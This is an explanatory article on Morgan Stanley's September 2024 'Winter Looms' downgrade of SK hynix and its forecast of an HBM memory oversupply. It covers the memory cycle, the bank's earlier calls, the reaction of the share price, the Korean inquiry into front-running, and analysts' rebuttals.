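# Morgan Stanley's "Winter Looms" report and its September 2024 forecast of an HBM oversupply

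## Memory chips, HBM and the outlook before September 2024

"Winter Looms" is a research report on memory chips that the American investment bank Morgan Stanley published on 15 September 2024. The bank forecast a downturn for the industry and a surplus in 2025 of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. It also told clients to cut their holdings of SK hynix, the South Korean company that led the HBM market. KED Global's *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade* (2024) described this as an about-turn within three months. Investors took the forecast seriously partly because an earlier warning from the bank, also with "winter" in its title, had come before a severe slump.

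### DRAM, NAND and HBM

Memory makers earn most of their revenue from two products, DRAM and NAND. DRAM is the fast working memory in computers, phones and servers, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND is a slower flash memory that keeps its data without power, so it is used for long-term storage. DRAM is usually the bigger business. At Micron, the American maker, it brought in 71% of revenue in 2023 and NAND 27%, according to Morningstar's *Micron Is Soaring* (2024).

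HBM is DRAM packaged as a stack. Makers place several DRAM dies (bare chips) on top of a base die and link them with vertical connections called through-silicon vias. The base die connects to the processor across an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains that each die in the stack uses only some of the data lines, but the dies work as independent channels at the same time, so the stack moves a great deal of data. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines and moves up to 2 terabytes a second, twice as much as HBM3. In 2024 the leading product was HBM3E, the generation between those two.

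An AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models, needs high memory bandwidth because a language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *TileLens* (2026) notes that for every token, the processor has to read all of the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) plus a stored record of the text so far, and it uses each weight only once. If a model has 140 gigabytes of weights and the memory delivers 2 terabytes a second, reading the weights takes 0.07 seconds, so a single user gets at most about 14 tokens a second, however fast the processor can multiply. Designers therefore put several HBM stacks around each accelerator. But *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) shows that the price of a gigabyte of HBM has risen over time, while the long-run trend for conventional DRAM, the DDR4 and DDR5 chips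 in PCs and ordinary servers, has been downward.

Three companies supply the HBM market: SK hynix, Samsung Electronics and Micron. Before a supplier can sell its HBM to a customer, the customer must test and approve it, a step known as qualification. The most important customer is the accelerator designer Nvidia, which in mid-2024 had not yet approved Samsung's HBM3E. Much of the argument about 2025 was over when Nvidia would approve it.

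HBM and conventional DRAM also compete for the same factories. Morgan Stanley estimated in June 2024 that a bit of HBM takes twice the wafer capacity of a bit of conventional DRAM, with more of the output lost to defects, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of its research, *Morgan Stanley* (2024). A maker that expands HBM production therefore reduces the supply of conventional DRAM. The bank also warned that Samsung, if it failed to qualify, might switch HBM capacity equivalent to more than 5 billion gigabits to conventional DRAM, increasing supply there.

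### The memory cycle

The memory market swings between shortage and surplus, in large part because plants take so long to build. When demand exceeds supply, prices and profits rise, and makers invest the money in new capacity. Morgan Stanley put the time needed to expand production at two to three quarters, and the time to build and start up a new plant at two to three years, according to Wallstreetcn's summary. SK hynix, for example, said in May 2024 that it would build its first plant at Yongin between March 2025 and May 2027, as Asia Economy's *This Year and Next Year HBM Also Sold Out* reported.

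While new capacity is being built, customers who fear a shortage buy more than they need and stockpile the excess, which makes demand look stronger than it is. The new capacity then comes into use, often when the industry needs it least. Customers draw on their stocks instead of ordering, and prices fall. Output is also slow to fall. In an October 2022 news story carried by Yole Group, Wi Min-bok of Daishin Securities said the drop comes about six months after an investment cut. By then, makers have usually stopped building new capacity, which leads to the next shortage. A typical chip cycle lasts about four years, according to The Asset, which draws on the research firm Morningstar.

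The downturn of 2022 and 2023 went through all of these steps. Locked-down consumers bought electronics during the pandemic and chips ran short. Demand for new devices then fell away when restrictions eased, and, as Lim (2024), in *AI boom still running hot*, recounts, manufacturers had overstocked. In October 2022 SK hynix (2022) spoke of an "unprecedented deterioration in market conditions", expected supply to go on exceeding demand, and said it would cut its investment for 2023 by more than half while trimming output of its less profitable products. Park (2023), in *Chipmaker suffers quarterly loss for first time in 10 years*, put the 2022 investment at 19 trillion won. The company's quarterly results show how quickly the business turned:

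| Quarter | SK hynix revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit or loss (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 13.81 | 4.19 |
| Q3 2022 | 10.98 | 1.66 |
| Q4 2022 | 7.67 | −1.91 |
| Q1 2023 | 5.09 | −3.40 |
| Q2 2023 | 7.31 | −2.88 |
| Q3 2023 | 9.07 | −1.79 |
| Q4 2023 | 11.31 | 0.35 |

The figures for the first quarter of 2023 come from SK hynix's release, as republished by TechPowerUp (2023), and those for the second quarter are the annual totals minus the other three quarters. The company first reported its loss for the fourth quarter of 2022 as 1.7 trillion won and later revised it. Revenue fell by almost two thirds in three quarters, and losses over the four unprofitable quarters totaled about 10 trillion won. For 2023, SK hynix (2024) reported an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won and a net loss of 9.14 trillion won, and revenue fell 27%. Its HBM3 sales still grew more than fivefold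 that year.

### The 2021 warning

Analysts at investment banks summarize their view of a share with a rating and a target price. Morgan Stanley's main ratings are overweight, equal-weight and underweight, which roughly mean buy, hold and sell. The target is the price the analyst expects the share to reach, usually in about a year. In June 2024, the bank rated SK hynix overweight with a target of 300,000 won, 26.6% above the market price at the time.

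On 11 August 2021, with DRAM prices still rising, Morgan Stanley published "Memory – Winter Is Coming". According to Asia Economy's *Morgan Stanley*, it was written by Shawn Kim, who also led the bank's work on Korean memory makers in 2024. The 2021 report was about conventional DRAM, not AI. The bank argued that supply was catching up with demand and prices were losing momentum. It expected a downturn to begin in the first quarter of 2022, with excess stocks weighing on the market for about a year. Hwang, in *Morgan Stanley Lowers Samsung Electronics Target Price to 89,000 Won*, reports that the bank cut SK hynix to underweight and lowered its target price from 156,000 won to 80,000. The shares fell 6.22%, a larger fall than any during the Covid-19 crisis. Only a week earlier, the bank had recommended staying overweight, according to Park (2021), in *A 2017 deja vu?*. The Hong Kong broker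 CLSA had downgraded both Korean makers two days before Morgan Stanley's report, while Goldman Sachs stayed optimistic, with a target of 177,000 won for SK hynix.

For several months the warning looked half right at best. Contract prices for PC DRAM fell 9.51% in October 2021, the steepest monthly drop in more than two years, but spot prices had begun to recover by early December, as *Winter is over?* (Park, 2021) reported. Later that month, Micron's results sent its shares up 10.54% in a day, and a Wedbush Securities analyst said the memory winter was "turning into spring". *Memory Semiconductor Winter Turns to Spring*, by Baek and Lee, took its headline from that phrase. SK hynix achieved record sales in the second quarter of 2022, before the collapse shown in the table above.

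Kim was right about the direction but wrong about the date by about two quarters, and people remembered the direction. When the bank turned cautious on memory again in July 2026, Financial News' *Cut Exposure to Samsung and SK, and Buy This Stock* (2026) wrote that the earlier downturn had cemented the bank's influence over the market.

The longer record is more mixed. In November 2017 Morgan Stanley lowered its target for Samsung because it expected NAND prices to fall and the company to make no gains the following year. Samsung's shares lost 5% in a day. A steep memory downturn followed in 2018 and 2019, but both Samsung and SK hynix earned record profits in 2018, so that call was also early, and a client who sold on it would have missed a year of record profits. In October 2022 the bank upgraded some Korean and Taiwanese chip stocks, the same month SK hynix called conditions unprecedented.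 BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that by the following July chip-share indices in both markets had risen more than 27%, and SK hynix was the top pick of Kim's team.

### What Morgan Stanley expected in mid-2024

By the spring of 2024 AI had pulled the industry out of its slump. On 2 May SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told reporters that the company had sold all of its HBM for 2024 and almost all of it for 2025. (Asia Economy reported from the same briefing that both years were sold out.) Kwak expected demand for AI memory to grow by about 60% a year in the medium to long term. On 27 May SK hynix's shares closed at a record 201,500 won, and Kim (2024), in *SK Hynix*, reported that market analysts expected further gains.

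Morgan Stanley was among the optimists. In May it saw "significant upside potential" in SK hynix, according to Asia Economy's *Morgan Stanley and BNP Paribas Agree "Concerns Over HBM 'Oversupply'"*. That month it also raised Micron from underweight to equal-weight and admitted it had underestimated AI memory, as TipRanks' *Micron upgraded to Equal Weight from Underweight at Morgan Stanley* reported. In early June the bank forecast a "super cycle". It expected 2025 supply to fall short of demand by 11% for HBM and by 23% for DRAM as a whole, because makers had cut investment so much in the downturn that capacity had been shrinking since the third quarter of 2022. It raised its target for SK hynix by 11% to 300,000 won. On 25 June Kim's team named the company its top pick and described it as "in a league of its own" in HBM, according to CNBC coverage reprinted in EMEA Tribune's *Morgan Stanley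 says memory stocks are set for new highs* (2024).

Morgan Stanley first became more cautious on 22 July, through a different team. Strategists under Jonathan Garner, who advise on whole markets and sectors, lowered Asian technology shares to equal-weight and dropped SK hynix from their focus list, along with the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. They cited high share prices and the approach of the first cut in American interest rates, and did not claim there would be a glut of HBM. In a separate report covered the same day, Kim and a colleague, Charlie Chan, wrote that they were "not calling for the 'end of the cycle'", but noted that chips remained a cyclical business. Bloomberg's *Tech Rout Deepens in Asia as Morgan Stanley Says Take Profits* (2024) quotes both reports. The analysts kept SK hynix at overweight, though by September they had trimmed their price target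 to 260,000 won.

A Korean broker had already raised concerns about HBM itself in a note of 26 July, *경기 및 HBM 수급 둔화 우려* (2024) (roughly, "concern over a slowing economy and a softer HBM market"). It kept a neutral rating on SK hynix and lowered its target price to 217,000 won, partly because it expected the HBM market to loosen once Samsung began supplying HBM3E to Nvidia in earnest.

On 20 August Morgan Stanley published a report that TrendForce (2024) calls "Prepare for the Peak" and Asia Economy's *Semiconductor Companies' Inventory at 5-6 Weeks Level* calls "Prepare for the Peak of the Semiconductor Industry". The bank forecast that revenue growth across the world's chip companies would peak at 21% in the third quarter and slow from the fourth. Kim's team explained the reasoning around the start of September, after Nvidia's shares fell even though it had reported a 122% rise in revenue.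 The team argued that share prices follow the rate of change in sales more than the level of sales, so they can drop while sales are still growing. Wallstreetcn's *What does the volatility of AI stocks mean?* gives the evidence, an average over ten past cycles. Chip shares beat the broad American market by 76 percentage points in the optimistic phase, which typically lasts two quarters, and lagged it by 13 points in the euphoric phase that follows. Ten cycles is a small sample, and an investor has to judge which phase the market is in while it is happening. The argument did not depend on a surplus, and in the same note the team allowed that supply might not catch up with demand until the end of 2025.

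Korean analysts thought even this was too gloomy. Kim Dong-won of KB Securities pointed out that memory makers held five to six weeks of inventory, against 12 to 14 at earlier peaks, and that their margins were about half those of 2017 and 2018. Chae Min-sook of Korea Investment & Securities criticized the models behind forecasts of an HBM surplus. Chae said forecasters were estimating supply from the makers' capacity for through-silicon vias, and got a surplus only by assuming that Samsung would run its lines at 100%. Because Samsung's qualification was late, Chae expected Nvidia to effectively depend on SK hynix alone until the first half of 2025. Chae also noted that HBM buyers fix prices once a year, while buyers of conventional DRAM negotiate every quarter, so HBM customers had not yet reached the point when they might cut orders.

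## What the report of 15 September 2024 predicted, and why

Shawn Kim and a colleague, Duan Liu, dropped this relative optimism on Sunday 15 September, while Korea was on holiday. Their report's full title was "Winter looms – double downgrade to underweight". Morgan Stanley has not made it public, so its contents are known only from quotations in the news and reporters' summaries. The quotations make the direction of the argument fairly clear, but most of the numbers come from the summaries.

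| Claim | Source of the wording | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The memory industry's year-on-year growth peaks in the fourth quarter of 2024 | Quotation | Growth rates in the following quarters |
| Conventional DRAM declines through 2026 | Quotation for weakening prices, summary for the decline to 2026 | Contract prices in 2025 and 2026 |
| HBM supply more than doubles in 2025 and passes demand | Quotation for competition and margins, summaries for the volumes | HBM prices and unsold stock |
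| Growth in AI investment at ten large technology companies drops from 52% to 8% | Summary | The companies' capital spending in 2025 |
| SK hynix's margins peak in early 2025, and its NAND business is weak | Quotation for NAND, summary for the timing | SK hynix's quarterly results |

### A peak in growth

The bank wrote that the fourth quarter of 2024 "marks the peak" of the cycle "in terms of the year-on-year rate of change", as KED Global quoted it. This prediction could come true without a downturn, because growth can slow while sales keep rising. If a maker's quarterly sales are 100 at the end of 2023, 170 at the end of 2024 and 200 at the end of 2025, growth falls from 70% to about 18%, yet sales are at a record. The prediction was also fairly safe because growth had been so high partly by comparison with the slump of 2023.

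The bank's analysts still expected "exceptional near-term earnings" from SK hynix, for which they wrote that "the sun is still shining", according to *SK Hynix, memory stocks tumble as Morgan Stanley turns bearish* (2024). Strong results for late 2024 would therefore not count against the forecast. The bank's prediction that profits would fall, and not just that growth would slow, depended on its other claims, about conventional DRAM and HBM.

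### Conventional DRAM

The analysts' most direct evidence came from price negotiations. They wrote that pricing was starting to weaken for the first time in two years and that buyers were agreeing to contracts "well below producers' quotations", as Bloomberg's *SK Hynix Shares Tumble on Double Downgrade at Morgan Stanley* (2024) reported. A wide gap between quotations, the prices makers ask for, and contract prices shows that buyers have gained bargaining power. Some leading sellers of memory had told the bank that "business is not so good". The bank blamed excess inventory and "overshipping", meaning makers had delivered more chips than their customers were using.

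The bank had already noticed some of this stock in June, when it was still forecasting a super cycle. According to Wallstreetcn, it noted then that some large PC makers would hold close to 20 weeks of memory. The bank took this as a reason to expect higher prices, since it showed customers putting security of supply ahead of cost. But customers with that much memory can also stop ordering for a while, and by September the bank was worried that they would.

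Demand for the finished devices was poor. *Morgan Stanley warns of challenges, but experts remain optimistic about AI demand*, a Chosun Ilbo article on Daum News, cited the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's estimate that first orders for Apple's iPhone 16 were 13% below those for the previous model. Supply was also growing. The Chinese maker CXMT was expanding quickly, and the broker Nomura expected its capacity to rise from 160,000 wafers a month to 300,000 in 2025. Morgan Stanley said CXMT was already adding to a surplus of DDR4, the older type of conventional DRAM. Samsung had reportedly decided to use its new P4 plant at Pyeongtaek only for DRAM.

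The bank concluded from this that conventional DRAM would peak in the fourth quarter of 2024 and then decline through 2026, according to TrendForce, citing the newspaper BusinessKorea. In June the bank had expected a severe DRAM shortage in 2025. The price data available in September gave little support for so large a change. A standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs had gone from $2.10 in May to $2.05 in August, a drop of about 2%. The bank was extrapolating from a decline that had only just begun, which is necessary to predict a peak in time.

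### HBM supply and AI investment

The bank differed most from other forecasters on HBM. It expected supply to more than double in 2025 as Samsung joined SK hynix and Micron as a supplier to Nvidia, KED Global reported. The report's summary concluded that supply would exceed demand by 2025, according to Asia Economy. In June the same team had forecast a shortage for 2025 and had seen Samsung's qualification as a way to keep Nvidia's supply from running short, but it now saw Samsung's expansion as a major cause of a surplus.

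Morgan Stanley expected growth in AI investment at ten large technology companies to drop from 52% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, according to the BusinessKorea account that TrendForce relayed. For every $100 the companies invested in 2023, they would invest $152 in 2024 and about $164 in 2025, so the yearly increase would shrink from $52 to $12. If HBM supply doubled in 2025, the companies would have to buy about 85% more HBM per dollar invested to absorb it. New accelerators that carry more memory could account for part of that increase, but hardly all of it.

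The 8% was close to what investors expected at the time, though it looks very low in hindsight. On 11 September the market consensus was that capital spending at the large American technology companies would grow only about 10% in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *Winter is coming?* (2024). Nomura, which disagreed with Morgan Stanley about HBM, accepted that the AI supply chain would be severely oversupplied if the consensus was right. But it doubted the consensus, with good reason. At the start of 2024 the market had expected spending to grow by about 20% that year, and by September Nomura expected nearly 50%. If the consensus for 2025 was too low by a similar amount, most of the reason to expect a surplus would disappear.

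Morgan Stanley forecast more investment growth over 2024 and 2025 combined than the Bloomberg forecast its critics preferred. Bloomberg's forecast, which covered 13 companies, had investment growing by 33.7% in 2024 and 13.4% in 2025, or about 52% over the two years, compared with 64% in the bank's forecast. Critics took Bloomberg's figures as proof that Morgan Stanley had underestimated AI spending, but the bank's growth forecast was lower only for 2025. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts cover different groups of companies.

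### The 66.7% surplus

The figures that most people remember from the report are an HBM supply of 250 billion gigabits in 2024 and a demand of 150 billion, which also come from BusinessKorea by way of TrendForce. Supply would exceed demand by 100 billion gigabits, or 66.7%, leaving 40% of the output unsold.

These volumes cannot be right. 250 billion gigabits is about 31 billion gigabytes. Nvidia's next accelerators would have eight HBM stacks each, according to KED Global's *Chip winter looming?* (2024). Even with 36-gigabyte stacks, which were large for the time, 31 billion gigabytes would be enough for more than 100 million accelerators.

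Other estimates were about a tenth as large. Nomura put HBM production and demand at 1.4 billion gigabytes in 2024, or about 11 billion gigabits, and at 22 to 24 billion gigabits in 2025. The Chinese broker Huafu Securities forecast 2025 demand equivalent to 16.6 billion gigabits, according to Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily's *Will there be an oversupply of HBM next year?*. In June, Morgan Stanley put the HBM capacity that Samsung might have to redirect at over 5 billion gigabits.

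The most likely explanation is a translation error. Korean has a unit for 100 million, *eok*, so 250 *eok* is 25 billion. Anyone who reads *eok* as "billion" gets a figure ten times too large. Other Korean business news in English contained similar errors that month. Shim and Bae (2024), in *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley’s chip winter view; oversupply unlikely*, gave one broker's forecast of HBM demand in 2025 as 220 billion gigabytes, which makes sense only as 22 billion gigabits. KED Global printed Samsung's forecast for the entire HBM market in 2025 as "25.0 gigabytes", although a single HBM stack can hold 36 gigabytes.

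The year looks wrong as well. A supply of 25 billion gigabits is close to Nomura's estimate for 2025 and more than twice its estimate for 2024. An oversupply of two thirds in 2024 would also contradict the bank's view that SK hynix was having an exceptional year. The bank probably meant that supply in 2025 would be 25 billion gigabits and demand 15 billion. This is inferred from the size of the numbers, and only the original report could confirm it. The 66.7% is the same in either unit, so it is the safer figure to use.

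### BNP Paribas and the problem of counting capacity

BNP Paribas had reached the same conclusion three days earlier, on 12 September. Its analyst Karl Ackerman downgraded Micron from outperform to underperform and cut his target price from $140 to $67. He expected the industry to have enough equipment to process about 315,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2024 and 400,000 by the end of 2025, against demand of 168,000 in 2025, according to *Micron Technology stock drops on Exane BNP downgrade* (2024).

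Ackerman worried mainly about the effect of the HBM surplus on conventional DRAM. Because HBM takes up so many wafers per bit, a maker that cannot sell it can use those wafers to make a lot of conventional DRAM. TipRanks' *‘Time to Bail Out,’ Says Analyst About Micron Stock* reports that Ackerman thought this could create a 6% surplus and push prices down faster than investors expected. Ackerman's earnings forecasts for Micron were 34% below consensus for 2025 and 45% below for 2026. Like Morgan Stanley, Ackerman expected the upswing in DRAM prices to peak late in 2024.

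By these figures, capacity would be 2.4 times demand. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because it compares capacity at the end of 2025 with demand over the whole year. If makers added equipment at a steady pace, average capacity in 2025 would be about 358,000 wafers a month, or 2.1 times demand.

The bigger difficulty is that installed capacity overstates saleable output. A capacity figure gives how many wafers the machines could process if they ran all the time, but some of the dies on each wafer are defective. The maker then stacks the good ones, and one bad die can spoil the whole stack, as the research firm Aranca points out in *HBM Capacity Cannibalization*. If each of 12 dies has a 98% chance of surviving the stacking, only about 78% of the stacks will work. Lower yields also mean that more wafers are needed to meet a given demand. If BNP assumed, say, that 70% of the output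 would be good and the true figure was 50%, the 168,000 wafers would become 235,000.

Even a working HBM stack is of little use until the main customer, Nvidia, approves it, and Samsung, which had a large share of the industry's HBM equipment, was still waiting for that approval. Goldman Sachs argued in October 2024 that makers were struggling to improve their yields and so could not raise supply quickly, according to Wallstreetcn's *Will HBM be in surplus next year?* (2024). A year later, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) still listed yield and certification as limits on supply. Nomura pointed to the makers' sales targets, which added up to 112% of the market for 2025. The 2024 targets had added up to about 105%, but no glut followed, partly because some makers had production trouble.

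Still, Asia Economy argued that makers could not afford to leave new plants and staff idle, and might gradually raise output even without orders. Yields might also improve, and Samsung might stop failing. The capacity figures were best read as the maximum the industry could produce if every maker succeeded at once.

### SK hynix and Samsung

SK hynix had the most to lose from such a surplus because it led the HBM market. The bank expected competition in HBM to hurt the company's "sustainable long-term margins". According to KED Global, the bank also expected SK hynix's operating margin to peak in early 2025, with a downturn for the whole memory sector later that year. The bank and the company disagreed mainly about the period after the first half of 2025, since Kwak, the chief executive, had told employees about a month earlier that the memory market would stay buoyant until then.

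The analysts' "primary concern" was in fact NAND. Once the boost from DRAM faded, they wrote, the company might be "left with a challenged NAND business that is already worsening". Lee, in *Samsung, SK hynix shares fall after Morgan Stanley warns of semiconductor down cycle*, quotes this passage, in which the analysts also warned that production was returning to normal and that capital spending on DRAM and HBM had risen sharply. The bank lowered its view of the Korean technology industry from neutral to cautious and changed its advice on the two companies as follows:

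| | SK hynix | Samsung Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Overweight to underweight | Overweight, unchanged |
| Target price (won) | 260,000 to 120,000 | 105,000 to 76,000 |
| Change in target | −54% | −27.6% |
| Closing price on 13 September (won) | About 162,800 | 64,400 |
| New target against that price | −26% | +18% |

The public quotations do not explain how the bank arrived at 120,000 won. Wallstreetcn's *Downgrade of Micron's rating, forecast of industry peaking, concerns about HBM oversupply*, a machine-translated digest of several Morgan Stanley notes, reports that SK hynix was trading at twice its book value (its assets minus its debts) and that the bank expected this multiple to fall to one at the bottom of the cycle, as in earlier downturns. The share price would then drop 51%, to about 80,000 won. Either the bank assumed a milder fall when it set its target, or the digest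 has garbled the calculation.

SK hynix was now the bank's "least preferred" memory stock worldwide, less than three months after it had been the top pick. "We prefer moving up to quality in Samsung and value-oriented end markets", Kim and Liu wrote. The bank expected both companies to suffer in a downturn. Samsung sold a great deal of conventional DRAM, and its push into HBM was a large part of the feared surplus. But the bank thought that Samsung's shares, which were already cheap, would hold up better. They had lost 21% that year, while SK hynix's were still slightly up even after the first day's fall, as Bloomberg noted.

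## The share price fall, the replies and the bank's partial admission, September to October 2024

Korean investors could not trade on the report at first because the stock exchange was closed for the Chuseok holiday. When it reopened on Thursday 19 September, SK hynix fell by as much as 11%, to 144,700 won, its lowest price since February. It then recovered to close at 152,800 won, down 6.14%, KED Global reported. The Kospi, Korea's main share index, barely moved that day, so investors were probably reacting to the report rather than to wider news. Samsung fell to a 52-week low of 62,400 won in the morning and closed at 63,100 won, down 2.02%, according to Lee in *Samsung, SK hynix shares fall after Morgan Stanley warns*.

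SK hynix shares recovered nearly all of the loss in two more trading days. The later prices below come from The Asia Business Daily's *Exchange Investigates Morgan Stanley Over 'SK Hynix Front-Running Allegations'*, Im's *Morgan Stanley faces scrutiny in Korea for suspected insider trading* (2024) and Jin's *Morgan Stanley raises SK hynix target stock price by eight percent*.

| Date | SK hynix closing price (won) | Change from 13 September |
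|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 162,800 | |
| 19 September | 152,800 | −6.1% |
| 20 September | 157,100 | −3.5% |
| 23 September | 162,000 | −0.5% |
| 25 October | 201,000 | +23.5% |

The shares stood at 248,500 won on 11 July, so they had lost about a third of their value before the bank told clients to sell.

Many in Korea took the report badly. Some in the chip industry called it a "witch hunt" against SK hynix, or an attempt to help the American companies Micron and Intel, Asia Economy reported. That theory is hard to reconcile with the bank's advice to move into Samsung, another Korean company. Korean brokers also rarely recommend selling. Im cites the data firm FnGuide, which counted 13,076 reports from Korean brokers in the year to 20 September, of which three were sells and 93% were buys. At global banks in Korea, more than 10% of reports were sells. An official at a Korean broker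 said that analysts who publish a sell report face complaints from investors and from the company. Korean brokers therefore had a reason to defend SK hynix whatever they privately thought, so the fact that many did is only weak evidence against the report.

### The sell order of 13 September

On 20 September the Korea Exchange confirmed it was looking into a large sale through Morgan Stanley's Seoul branch. On 13 September, the last trading day before the report, the branch executed sell orders for 1,011,719 SK hynix shares, worth about 165 billion won ($124 million) at that day's close. It had sold 351,228 the day before. The second-largest seller on the 13th, J.P. Morgan, sold 500,000, according to The Korea Times' *Morgan Stanley faces scrutiny for large stock sale*. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), Korea's financial watchdog, then asked the bank for documents. The suspicion was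 front-running, which means trading ahead of a report with knowledge of its contents.

Korean law bars the publisher of a market analysis from trading the securities it covers for 24 hours, an FSS spokesperson said in a story carried by the Taipei Times. The Korea Times describes the ban as running from when the research is final until 24 hours after its release. On that reading, it would cover an order placed two days before publication if Kim and Liu had already finished their report. If the ban began only at publication, it would not cover that order.

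The sales figures show only which broker handled the trades, and a broker executes orders for clients as well as for itself, so the shares may have belonged to clients. A client who sold on 13 September without knowing about the report broke no rule. The Korea Times noted for this reason that the orders did not by themselves indicate unfair trading, and that the FSS would start by identifying the parties. Yoon, Park and Shim (2024), in *Korea Exchange looks into Morgan Stanley's sale of SK hynix shares*, put the branch's net sales that day at 788,678 shares, which means that it also bought about 223,000. A desk that serves many clients would be expected to trade in both directions, but this does not show who was selling. To prove insider trading, the authorities would need evidence that people involved in the order had access to non-public information.

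Kim reports in *Korea Exchange probes SK Hynix sell order at Morgan Stanley's Seoul office* that an exchange official played down the check as "part of our regular practice". The exchange also stressed that market rumours, not evidence of wrongdoing, had prompted it. Sungbok Lee of the Korea Capital Market Institute, who used to work for the regulator, said the FSS would have done the same with a Korean firm. Morgan Stanley declined to comment.

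Neither the exchange nor the FSS appears to have announced a result, and there is no public finding that the bank or any of its clients broke the rules. A Taiwanese article from August 2026, *摩根史坦利 Sean Kim 頻發半導體預警 南韓股市劇震凸顯產業挑戰* (roughly, "Morgan Stanley's Sean Kim issues repeated chip warnings"), describes the inquiries but gives no outcome (吳, 2026).

### The analysts' objections

Most critics based their argument on how customers buy HBM. Makers of conventional DRAM produce standard chips and then look for buyers, so unsold stock can pile up. With HBM, the customer approves the product and agrees on a volume first. Hwang Min-seong of Samsung Securities expected SK hynix to make only what it had contracted to sell, according to Shim and Bae. Hwang forecast that the company's HBM capacity would rise from 130,000 units a month at the end of 2024 to 150,000 at the end of 2025.

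That is an increase of 15%, while Morgan Stanley expected the industry's supply to more than double. But the year-end figures understate the growth in 2025 output, because SK hynix was more than doubling its capacity during 2024. If it began that year at 65,000 units, its average capacity would be 97,500 in 2024 and 140,000 in 2025, a rise of 44%. The rest of the increase Morgan Stanley expected would have to come from better yields and from Samsung and Micron.

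Contracts make a glut less likely but do not rule one out. A customer that has ordered too much still has to take delivery, so the surplus first builds up in its warehouse and leads to weak orders a year later. Makers might also produce without orders to keep new plants busy. Industry insiders told Asia Economy that HBM might become "like water or oil", which people buy on price because they notice no difference in quality. Customer approval would then no longer protect any maker. HBM was a long way from that in September 2024, when Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, still could not get Nvidia to approve its HBM3E.

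Hwang also asked why Nvidia would seek more HBM from Samsung if a surplus was coming. Even when supply is ample, another supplier protects a buyer if one maker has production trouble and helps it negotiate prices. Nvidia's interest was good evidence that HBM was scarce in 2024, but Morgan Stanley was predicting what would happen after Samsung qualified. The Asia Business Daily's *'HBM 3rd Place' Micron's Surprise Earnings* reports the forecast that a surplus would emerge if Samsung passed the HBM3E quality test and began full-scale supply to Nvidia. A further delay at Samsung was therefore the biggest risk to the forecast.

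Morgan Stanley's forecast of an HBM oversupply was consistent with its positive view of Nvidia and of TSMC, the contract chipmaker, though other critics thought the two contradicted each other. Nvidia could sell many more accelerators while memory makers expanded even faster, and Nvidia would then pay less for its memory.

Some forecasters published their own figures for 2025. The table gives them in billions of gigabits, with the press's unit errors corrected, and uses the probable reading of Morgan Stanley's forecast.

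| Forecaster | HBM supply in 2025 (billion Gb) | HBM demand in 2025 (billion Gb) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 25 | 15 | Surplus of 10 |
| Samsung Electronics | 25 | 25 | Balance |
| Shinyoung Securities | 19 | 22 | Shortage of 3 |

Samsung's forecast comes from KED Global and Shinyoung's from Shim and Bae. Samsung expected as much supply as Morgan Stanley did and disagreed only about demand, where it had an interest in a high figure. Shinyoung expected about a quarter less supply than the bank and almost 50% more demand. The disagreement was therefore mostly about demand, although the critics talked more about supply.

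The research firm TrendForce was "less pessimistic" than the bank about DRAM as a whole. Its senior vice president Avril Wu acknowledged that prices had weakened over the previous two quarters but expected the average selling price to rise in 2025, partly because HBM was taking capacity away from conventional DRAM. This forecast and Morgan Stanley's prediction of falling conventional prices could both have come true, because an average that includes HBM can rise while conventional DRAM gets cheaper. Suppose the price per bit of conventional DRAM falls from 100 to 90, while HBM stays at 500 and grows from 3% to 6% of all bits. The average still rises, from 112 to about 115.

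Some observers went further and argued that shifting capacity to HBM would make conventional DRAM and NAND scarce too. KED Global reports that the bank dismissed such arguments as "just statements of likelihood".

Many of the analysts who disputed the report still agreed that demand for PCs and phones was slowing, and several Korean brokers had recently cut their forecasts for the chipmakers' third-quarter earnings. Nomura expected Korean makers to cope by producing less DDR4 and more DDR5. Mirae Asset Securities kept its target of 260,000 won for SK hynix and forecast that the company's operating profit would grow by 71% in 2025.

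### Results from Micron and Samsung

Micron was the first of the three HBM makers to report after the downgrade. On 25 September it announced revenue of $7.75 billion for the quarter to 29 August, up 93% from a year earlier, and forecast about $8.7 billion for the next quarter, above the $8.32 billion analysts had expected. *Micron Technology sees largest gain in nearly 13 years* (King, 2024) reported that its shares rose 15% the next day, the largest daily gain since December 2011. In Seoul, SK hynix was up 8.8% and Samsung 3.8% during trading, according to *South Korean shares climb over 2% as chipmakers rally* (Business Recorder, 2024). SK hynix also announced that day that it had begun mass production of a 36-gigabyte, 12-layer HBM3E stack.

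Micron's results were only limited evidence against Morgan Stanley's forecast, though Korean newspapers treated them as a rebuttal. The quarter had ended before the report came out, and the bank's warning was about 2025. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put its HBM revenue for the fiscal year at "several hundred millions of dollars", out of $25.1 billion in total, so HBM explains little of the company's growth. Micron did say that it had sold all its HBM for 2025 at fixed prices, but it had said so before, so Morgan Stanley could have taken that into account.

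Parts of Micron's remarks fit the bank's account. PC makers had built up stocks of memory because they expected higher prices and tight supply, and Micron did not expect healthier inventories until spring 2025. Phone makers were in a similar position. Micron also aimed to raise its share of the HBM market to match its share of the overall DRAM market during 2025, which meant adding HBM supply in the same year as Samsung. But it expected the HBM market to be worth over $25 billion in 2025, up from about $4 billion in 2023.

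On 8 October Samsung, Morgan Stanley's preferred Korean stock, estimated its third-quarter operating profit at 9.1 trillion won, against a forecast of 10.3 trillion, and apologized. Jin, Lee and Yang (2024), in *Samsung apologises for disappointing profit as it struggles in AI chips*, reported that sales of Samsung's HBM3E to an unnamed major customer had been delayed. The company also said that Chinese rivals were increasing their supply of older chips and that some phone makers were using up their inventories.

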